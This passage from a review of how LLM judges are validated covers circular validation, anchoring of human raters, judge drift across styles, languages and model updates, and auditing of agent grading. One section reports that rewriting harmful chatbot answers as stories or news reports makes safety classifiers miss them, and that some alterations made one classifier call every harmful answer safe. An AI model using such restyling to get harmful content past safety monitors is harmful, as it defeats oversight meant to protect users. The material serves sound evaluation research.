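The 14 judges in AICET's summary were similarly lenient. They correctly identified more than 96% of the valid feedback but less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

The researchers then measured what happens when a benchmark writer deletes the pairs a model flags. Their main filter, chosen in advance, used Gemini's ratings. They tested ten open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. Among pairs whose labels most people supported, the tested models scored 18.9 points lower on those Gemini had flagged than on those it had accepted. Deleting everything Gemini flagged raised their scores by 5.6 points more than deleting the same number of pairs at random.

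In one French pair, 92% of the raters preferred a sentence with the word "matériaux" to one with "médiums". All seven model checkers (three models with two methods each, and a panel) flagged the pair, and only two of the ten tested models got it right. Deleting such a pair removes a question that people find easy and most models get wrong. The checkers and the tested models probably err on the same pairs because they learned from similar text, but the study is correlational and doesn't test this.

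The researchers repeated the experiment on 756 Dutch pairs after fixing every prompt, filter and criterion in advance.

| | English and French | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Lower scores on supported pairs that Gemini flagged | 18.9 points (95% interval 15.8 to 22.1) | 13.4 points (5.4 to 21.1) |
| The same for pairs that one person flagged | 13.7 points | 8.5 points |
| Rise in scores beyond random deletion | 5.6 points | 1.6 points |
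| Combinations of checker and tested model with lower scores on flagged pairs | 70 of 70 | 66 of 70 |

The second row shows that the pairs people doubted were also hard. In English and French, the pairs Gemini flagged were harder than those a single person flagged, but the difference in Dutch could be due to chance. A majority of three people flagged pairs that were about as hard as Gemini's. The fairest test of inflation is therefore to compare a benchmark filtered by Gemini with one filtered by people. In French, Gemini's filter deleted 426 pairs, only 85 of which had bad labels, and every tested model scored higher on Gemini's version, by 3.4 points on average. In English and Dutch, average scores on the two versions were almost the same.

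Changing the filter hardly affected the rankings: at most two of the 45 pairs among the ten models swapped places. Model validation is therefore tolerable for finding out which model is best at grammar, but not for measuring how close models are to human speakers. The researchers recommend using the model to flag doubtful items, then having people judge them as an outside reference instead of deleting them.

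### When the human labels depend on the judge

A study that uses human labels can still be partly circular, for example if raters see the judge's verdict before they decide. In *The LLM Effect*, Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) had four policy experts assign topics to paragraphs of interviews about AI policy in India. Each expert labelled one interview unaided and another with GPT-4's labels already in place, which they could correct. The experts confirmed 44% of GPT-4's labels on average when working unaided, and 71% when they could see them.

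GPT-4's labels were the same in both conditions, so its measured precision rose by 27 points without any improvement in the model. The size of the effect is uncertain, since the study had four experts and four interviews. Some of the increase may be legitimate, because a suggestion can remind an expert of a topic they overlooked, but a validation study can't separate useful reminders from deference. The experts also worked more than twice as fast with the suggestions, which suggests they checked less. The safeguard is to collect the human labels before anyone sees a verdict. The same safeguard applies to auditor models, since *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) finds that earlier scores compromise a judge's independence.

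Blind labels can lose their independence if researchers re-examine only the ones that differ from the judge's. In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) tested whether models refuse programming requests that nobody could fulfil, using Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge. They labelled 138 responses without seeing the judge's verdicts, then went back and resolved every disagreement. The judge agreed with the resulting labels on 94% of responses, with a kappa of 0.91. Agreement before this review can't have been higher and was probably lower.

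A second look at the disagreements is sensible because people make mistakes, but it finds only the human mistakes that lower the judge's agreement score. Suppose that out of 100 answers the judge gets 20 wrong and a person gets 10 wrong, including 8 on which both make the same mistake. They disagree on 14 answers and agree on 86. If the person corrects their own 2 mistakes among the disagreements, agreement rises to 88%, although the judge is right only 80% of the time. If the person also changes 3 correct labels to match the judge's wrong ones, agreement rises to 91%.

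Researchers can prevent this by also re-examining a random sample of the agreements, without telling the reviewer which labels the judge disputed. In the example, reviewing half of the 86 agreements would uncover about 4 of the 8 shared mistakes. Researchers should also report the agreement from before the re-examination. In one cleaner comparison, Dasu and colleagues agreed with the judge on 29 of 30 labels without having seen its verdicts. Those labels were for a different question, how an error shows up in the code.

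The third route is tuning the judge's prompt on the validation set. Suppose a developer tries 20 prompts on the same 100 labelled answers, and each prompt would agree with people 80% of the time in the long run. Chance alone moves each result by about 4 points, so if the results are independent, the best prompt will score around 87%. On new answers it will fall back to about 80%. Real prompts produce overlapping verdicts, which reduces the inflation, but a developer who rewrites the prompt after reading each disagreement can fit the labels more closely than chance would. Dasu and colleagues calibrated six rules in their rubric against human labels. If those labels came from the same 138 responses, the 94% partly measures how well the rules fit that sample.

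The safeguard is to use separate sets of human labels for tuning and testing the judge. *Set up a basic judge model (part 1)*, a guide from Google's Chrome for Developers, recommends refining the prompt on one dataset until the judge's verdicts consistently match the human ones, then testing the judge on new inputs. If the developer changes the prompt again because of the test result, the second set has become part of the tuning, and the next test needs fresh labels.

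## Does agreement measured once hold in later use?

Agreement measured once often doesn't hold in later use. An agreement figure describes one judge model with one prompt, grading one set of items from one set of chatbots or agents, and a change in any of these can raise or lower it. *PromptOps* (2026) uses the term "judge drift" for an unchanged judge's loss of agreement with the human standard, which new users, new policies or new kinds of cases can cause. Some drift occurs even when the judge's error rates stay the same, because false alarms make up a larger share of its flags when real failures become rarer. The error rates can also change.

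### Systems of similar quality

Researchers usually validate a judge by having it rank a varied set of chatbots, but developers then use it for the much harder task of comparing two versions of the same chatbot. In *The Progress Illusion*, Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2025) measured the difference for eight automatic evaluators, most of them built on a judge model. They took their human ranking from Chatbot Arena, where users vote between the answers of two anonymous models. For each evaluator, they calculated Kendall's τ between its ranking and the human one over all pairs of models, then over only the pairs with close scores.

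| Evaluator | All pairs | Under 10 points apart | Under 5 points | Under 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.20 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| MixEval-Hard | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.08 |

Leaving ties aside, a τ of 0.87 means the evaluator and the humans put 93% of pairs in the same order, and a τ of 0.20 means 60%. Recent papers report improvements of about two points on these benchmarks. According to Xu and colleagues, more than 90% of recent papers on preference optimisation, a common way of training chatbots, report only AlpacaEval results.

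Some of the drop is unavoidable because people also struggle to rank two nearly equal models. The researchers also acknowledge doubts about Chatbot Arena's reliability. The low figures show that the high overall correlation came mostly from easy comparisons, not that the judge grades individual answers worse when the models are close.

The choice of reference model matters too. AlpacaEval scores a chatbot by how often the judge prefers its answers to those of one fixed model. If that model is far better than two chatbots, both lose nearly every comparison, and their scores don't show which is better. This happens even with human votes. Xu and colleagues used 55,000 published votes from Chatbot Arena to rank models by their win rate against a single reference. For ten different references, the correlation with the official ranking was only 0.40 to 0.58, and it was lowest for the model that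 AlpacaEval uses. Noise explains part of the disagreement, since each of these rankings used only 3,400 to 7,400 votes.

A judge model that ranks current systems well may still misjudge a new one. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025), which discusses judges of search results, therefore recommends measuring agreement on individual items as well as on rankings.

### The same content in a different style

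In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested whether writing style affects judges trained specifically to detect harmful answers. They took 100 chatbot answers, half of which a majority of three people had labelled harmful, and had another model rewrite each as a bulleted list, a news report and a story. A human labelled the rewritten answers and agreed with the original labels at least 99% of the time in every style. The table shows the false negative rate, which is the share of harmful answers that the judge called safe.

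| Judge | Original | Bulleted list | News report | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 14% | 24% | 36% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 50% | 48% | 52% | 70% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 2% | 2% | 12% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4% | 2% | 4% | 2% |

The largest increase, 24 percentage points, was for the HarmBench classifier, which missed 18 of the 50 harmful stories, compared with 6 of the 50 harmful original answers. Its overall accuracy fell much less, from 83% to 75%, because it also raised fewer false alarms on stories. Both changes would improve a chatbot's safety score, because the classifier would flag only 39% of the stories, compared with 55% of the original answers. A chatbot that switched to storytelling would therefore seem much safer while giving equally harmful answers.

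The experiment used 50 harmful answers, so the smaller differences in the table could be chance, and all four judges are from 2024 or earlier. But it shows that a validation set written in one style can't establish a judge's error rate in another. A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers is also a poor guide to its accuracy on answers designed to deceive it. WildGuard was the most accurate judge on the original answers, but Eiras and colleagues found that some deliberate alterations made it call every harmful answer safe.

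A policy change can cause a similar failure. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, gave 13 judges new definitions of safety and new information about the context. The judges could learn from new information, but they were unlikely to change their verdicts when it conflicted with their built-in standard of safety. So a company that starts allowing something it used to prohibit can't assume that editing the judge's prompt will change its verdicts.

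### Agents that work in different ways

An agent is a model that carries out a task by taking a series of actions, such as opening web pages and running tools. A judge that grades an agent reads the record of these actions, called a trajectory. Ameur and colleagues cite an analysis of web agents in which three judges recognised 84% to 88% of the successes among the shortest third of trajectories, but 18% to 48% among the longest third. The analysis doesn't show that length caused the drop, since long trajectories may come from harder tasks. Either way, a judge's error rates will differ between an agent that takes few steps and one that takes many.

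Suppose a judge accepts 88% of successes with short trajectories, 36% of successes with long ones, and 10% of failures regardless of length. A developer measures the judge's error rates on agent A and uses them to correct the scores of both A and B.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 60% |
| Share of successes with long trajectories | 10% | 50% |
| Successes that the judge recognises | 82.8% | 62% |
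| Success rate according to the judge | 46.4% | 41.2% |
| Success rate after correction with A's error rates | 50% | 42.9% |

The correction is exactly right for A and 17 points too low for B, so the better agent comes second. Ameur and colleagues derive the general formula for this bias:

B = [θ(s − s₀) + (1 − θ)(t₀ − t)] / (s₀ + t₀ − 1)

θ is the agent's true success rate, s and t are the judge's sensitivity and specificity on that agent, and s₀ and t₀ are the values measured earlier. For agent B, the bias is 0.6 × (0.62 − 0.828) / 0.728, or −0.171. Two agents change places when the difference between their biases is larger than the true gap between them, which here is 10 points.

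Taking a majority vote over several runs of the judge can make this worse, because the vote makes the more common verdict even more common, including when that verdict is wrong. With three independent runs, the judge would recognise 96% of the short successes instead of 88%, but only 30% of the long ones instead of 36%.

In a simulation with four agents, the researchers gave the correction the judge's exact average error rates. Its estimates were still off by up to 24.5 points, and it never ranked the agents correctly in 250 attempts. The researchers also measured the judge separately for 48 combinations of trajectory length, task type and tool use. With 600 human labels, only 21% of the target agent's trajectories fell into combinations with enough labels, and the average error was 18.8 points. Even with 4,800 labels, the average error was 7.7 points.

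The proposed remedy is to keep auditing. People label a random sample of each agent's trajectories, and the judge's verdicts are used only to make the estimate from that sample more precise. When people labelled 12% of an agent's trajectories in the same simulation, the average error was about 2 points. This works however the judge's errors vary, because the sample comes from the agent being scored.

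A developer who audits continually will also look at the results continually, which calls for a confidence sequence. Ameur and colleagues build one from a series of bets. Each possible success rate θ gets a stake of 1. After every task, the method multiplies the stake by 1 + λW, where λ is a small bet size chosen in advance and W is:

- m − θ + (Y − m) / φ, if a person labelled the trajectory
- m − θ, if nobody did

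Here m is the predicted chance of success given the judge's verdict, Y is the human label (1 for success and 0 for failure), and φ is the chance that the trajectory was selected for labelling. If θ is the true success rate, W averages zero and the bet is fair. A second stake is multiplied by 1 − λW at each step to detect errors in the opposite direction. For the true rate, the average of the two stakes has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The 95% interval therefore consists of every θ whose average stake is below 20, and it stays valid however often the developer checks it and whenever they decide to stop.

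These intervals require tasks drawn independently and an agent that doesn't change, so an updated agent needs a new audit. The evidence for the whole procedure comes mainly from simulations, not from live judges grading real agents.

### Rare failures at MagicSchool

MagicSchool's experience shows what happens when a judge looks for failures that hardly ever occur. Over six months, its judges reported 140,000 failures in 2.5 million evaluations, and a second model failed to confirm 94% of them. The company then made three changes to 21 judges, which Rohlfs and colleagues describe in detail in *When Evaluators Cry Wolf*:

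- A judge could run up to five times on the same item, and the item counted as a failure only if every run agreed.
- The team chose a model for each judge. Claude Sonnet 4.5 handled most questions about tone and teaching, while GPT-5.4 did most of the checks on mathematics and structure.
- The team softened the rubrics, for example by requiring a failure to be unambiguous or to dominate the answer.

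The old rubric for sycophancy failed any answer with three phrases of excessive praise close together. The new one requires at least five, and the praise must also visibly crowd out the educational content. The team didn't test the new rubrics, new models and extra runs separately, but its records suggest that the rubrics mattered most. For three of the most critical judges, going from one run to three reduced flags by about 40%. Five judges still run only once, so their improvement came entirely from the new rubrics and models.

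On 2,482 synthetic test cases, the number of flags fell from 4,002 to 88 while the number of correct flags rose from 24 to 43, raising precision from 0.6% to 49%. This improvement may not carry over to real conversations, because the team designed the test cases to be risky. If real failures are rarer in ordinary use, precision will be lower. The team also used these cases to choose between rubrics and models, so the result probably overstates precision somewhat.

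Correct flags rose from 24 to 43, which is odd because the system had become stricter about raising flags. Either the old judges missed at least 19 real failures, or the first review wrongly dismissed some flags. That review relied partly on fixed rules, whereas people checked all 88 of the later flags. Nobody labelled the cases that no judge flagged, so the number of failures that both versions missed is unknown.

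The judges caught all 570 synthetic failures that the team wrote, but these were blatant, such as an answer that ignores a student's mention of self-harm. The test could still expose a weak judge, since one of the old judges had caught only 73% of its examples. However, each judge had only 12 to 79 examples. A judge that catches all 12 could still miss about a quarter of such failures, and one that catches all 79 could miss nearly 5%.

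How the team selected the examples limits the result more than their number does. The team kept an example only if human reviewers and several language models all agreed that it was a failure, so the set excludes failures that people recognise but models overlook. The team also rejected any version of a critical judge that missed an example, so these judges had to score perfectly to be deployed.

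The set therefore covers only obvious failures, but requiring a unanimous vote is most likely to cause misses when failures are subtle. If each run has a 90% chance of catching a subtle failure and the runs are independent, all five catch it only 59% of the time. MagicSchool records split votes at a lower priority, and Rohlfs and colleagues say this trade-off would be wrong for a system that must block harmful content immediately.

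### Other languages

Many researchers validate a judge in English and then use it in other languages. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) reviewed 33 papers that used judges in multilingual settings or for languages with little training data. Twenty-three compared the judge with human or other reference labels in at least one language. Eight reported no check, and two checked only whether the judge was consistent with itself.

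Even the count of 23 papers overstates how much validation took place. In one of them, researchers built a judge model to rate dialogue in English, French, German, Italian and Chinese but compared it with human ratings only in English. One of the eight papers without any check used a judge in 18 languages, including Telugu, Swahili and Yorùbá, and treated its preferences as correct.

The survey also cites evidence that results don't transfer across languages. One study tested judges in 25 languages and found that their consistency was low, with an average Fleiss' kappa of about 0.3, and was especially poor in languages with little training data. Larger models and multilingual training didn't directly solve the problem. Another study found that GPT-4 tended to score higher than people when human raters disagreed, especially in languages with little training data or a non-Latin script. A judge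 validated only in English could therefore overrate a chatbot's answers in Yorùbá. The survey recommends collecting human labels for at least a small sample in each language.

Judges aren't always more consistent in English, however. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had up to 12 judges score student essays with an original and a reworded rubric. For Portuguese essays, rewording the rubric barely changed the order of the judges from strictest to most lenient (τ = 0.89). For English essays, the order changed much more (τ = 0.56). The two sets of essays and rubrics differed in more than language, so English may not have caused the difference. Still, the results show that a test of one prompt in one language is weak evidence of how judges will score with a different prompt or language.

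### Updates to the judge

A provider can replace the model behind a judge without the user changing anything. At MagicSchool, an upgrade by the provider cut the pass rate for factual accuracy from 97% to 11% in a single day, and the team had to spend time confirming that its products hadn't become worse.

Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer judges on 977 Portuguese essays, scored from 0 to 1,000. Every upgrade changed the average score by more than chance would explain. The smallest change was 19 points and the largest was 133, when Claude Sonnet 4.6 replaced Sonnet 4.5. In that case, the correlation with human scores rose slightly, from 0.51 to 0.53, but weighted kappa fell from 0.36 to 0.25. Anyone who checked only the correlation would have approved the upgrade. A school that made this switch between two exams would have seen the average score fall by 133 points even if the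 students wrote equally well on both.

A new version of a judge model can score more leniently than the old one and select different items. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three open models score machine learning research proposals. Two of the new versions gave higher average scores. Each of the three upgrades replaced between 37% and 59% of the proposals in the top 30%. Repeated runs of the same version also change the selection, but the upgrades changed it by 12 to 35 percentage points more.

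The right response to a new version of a judge model depends on how its scores changed. If all scores move by a similar amount, the developer can adjust them. This wouldn't have worked for Google's Gemma, whose new version was stricter with weak proposals and more lenient with strong ones. The new version also separated sound proposals from flawed ones much better, so it may be the better judge, but when scores change this way they aren't comparable with the old ones, and the developer has to grade everything again. The new version of Mistral Small was unusable for this task because it gave 93% of the proposals the same score, even though it still wrote a specific explanation for each. Zhang and Yang found that about 200 calls to the judges on a fixed set of proposals were enough to tell these situations apart, though they set the thresholds after seeing some of the data.

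When scores fall gradually in a live product, the developer also has to work out whether the product or the judge has changed. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) separates the two with anchors, which are fixed answers that people have already labelled. Changes in the product can't affect these answers, so if the judge starts to score them differently, the judge must have changed.

Li tested this on simulated streams of real answers, replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash partway through. The switch changed average scores by at most about 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 200 anchors and one re-scored after every five answers, the method detected the change in 60 of 60 runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on another, typically after about 500 answers. With 50 anchors and one re-scored after every twenty answers, it detected the change in only 7% of runs. Repeating an ordinary significance test after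 every new score is a poor alternative because it raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed.

Changing a judge's prompt can affect its scores more than changing the model. When Li kept the same model but told it to score more strictly, average scores fell by up to 0.23. A judge therefore needs to be validated again after its prompt is edited.

### When to revalidate

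| What changed | What to check |
|---|---|
| The judge model, its prompt or its rubric | Score the same anchors with the old and new versions before switching |
| The chatbot or agent under evaluation | Have people label a random sample of its own outputs |
| The gap between the systems is smaller than in the validation | Have people compare the two systems directly |
| The style, subject or language of the answers | Label a sample of the new kind, including enough harmful answers to measure misses |
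| The policy that the judge applies | Relabel the validation set, and test cases on which the old and new policies differ |
| Nothing that the developer knows of | Re-score the anchors regularly and keep labelling a small random sample of new outputs |

The last row requires both checks because each detects a different problem. Anchors can show that the judge has changed, but not that users have started asking for stories. A fresh random sample can show the new requests, but without anchors it is harder to tell whether the judge or the answers changed.

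The number of anchors needed depends on the smallest change that would matter. In the essay study, re-scoring 20 essays with both versions would have detected four of the five upgrades at least 86% of the time, but detecting the 19-point shift required about 100 essays. Developers should also save the judge's scores for the anchors while the old version is still available. One of the models Sunkavalli used became inaccessible during the study, after which nobody could have run the comparison from scratch.
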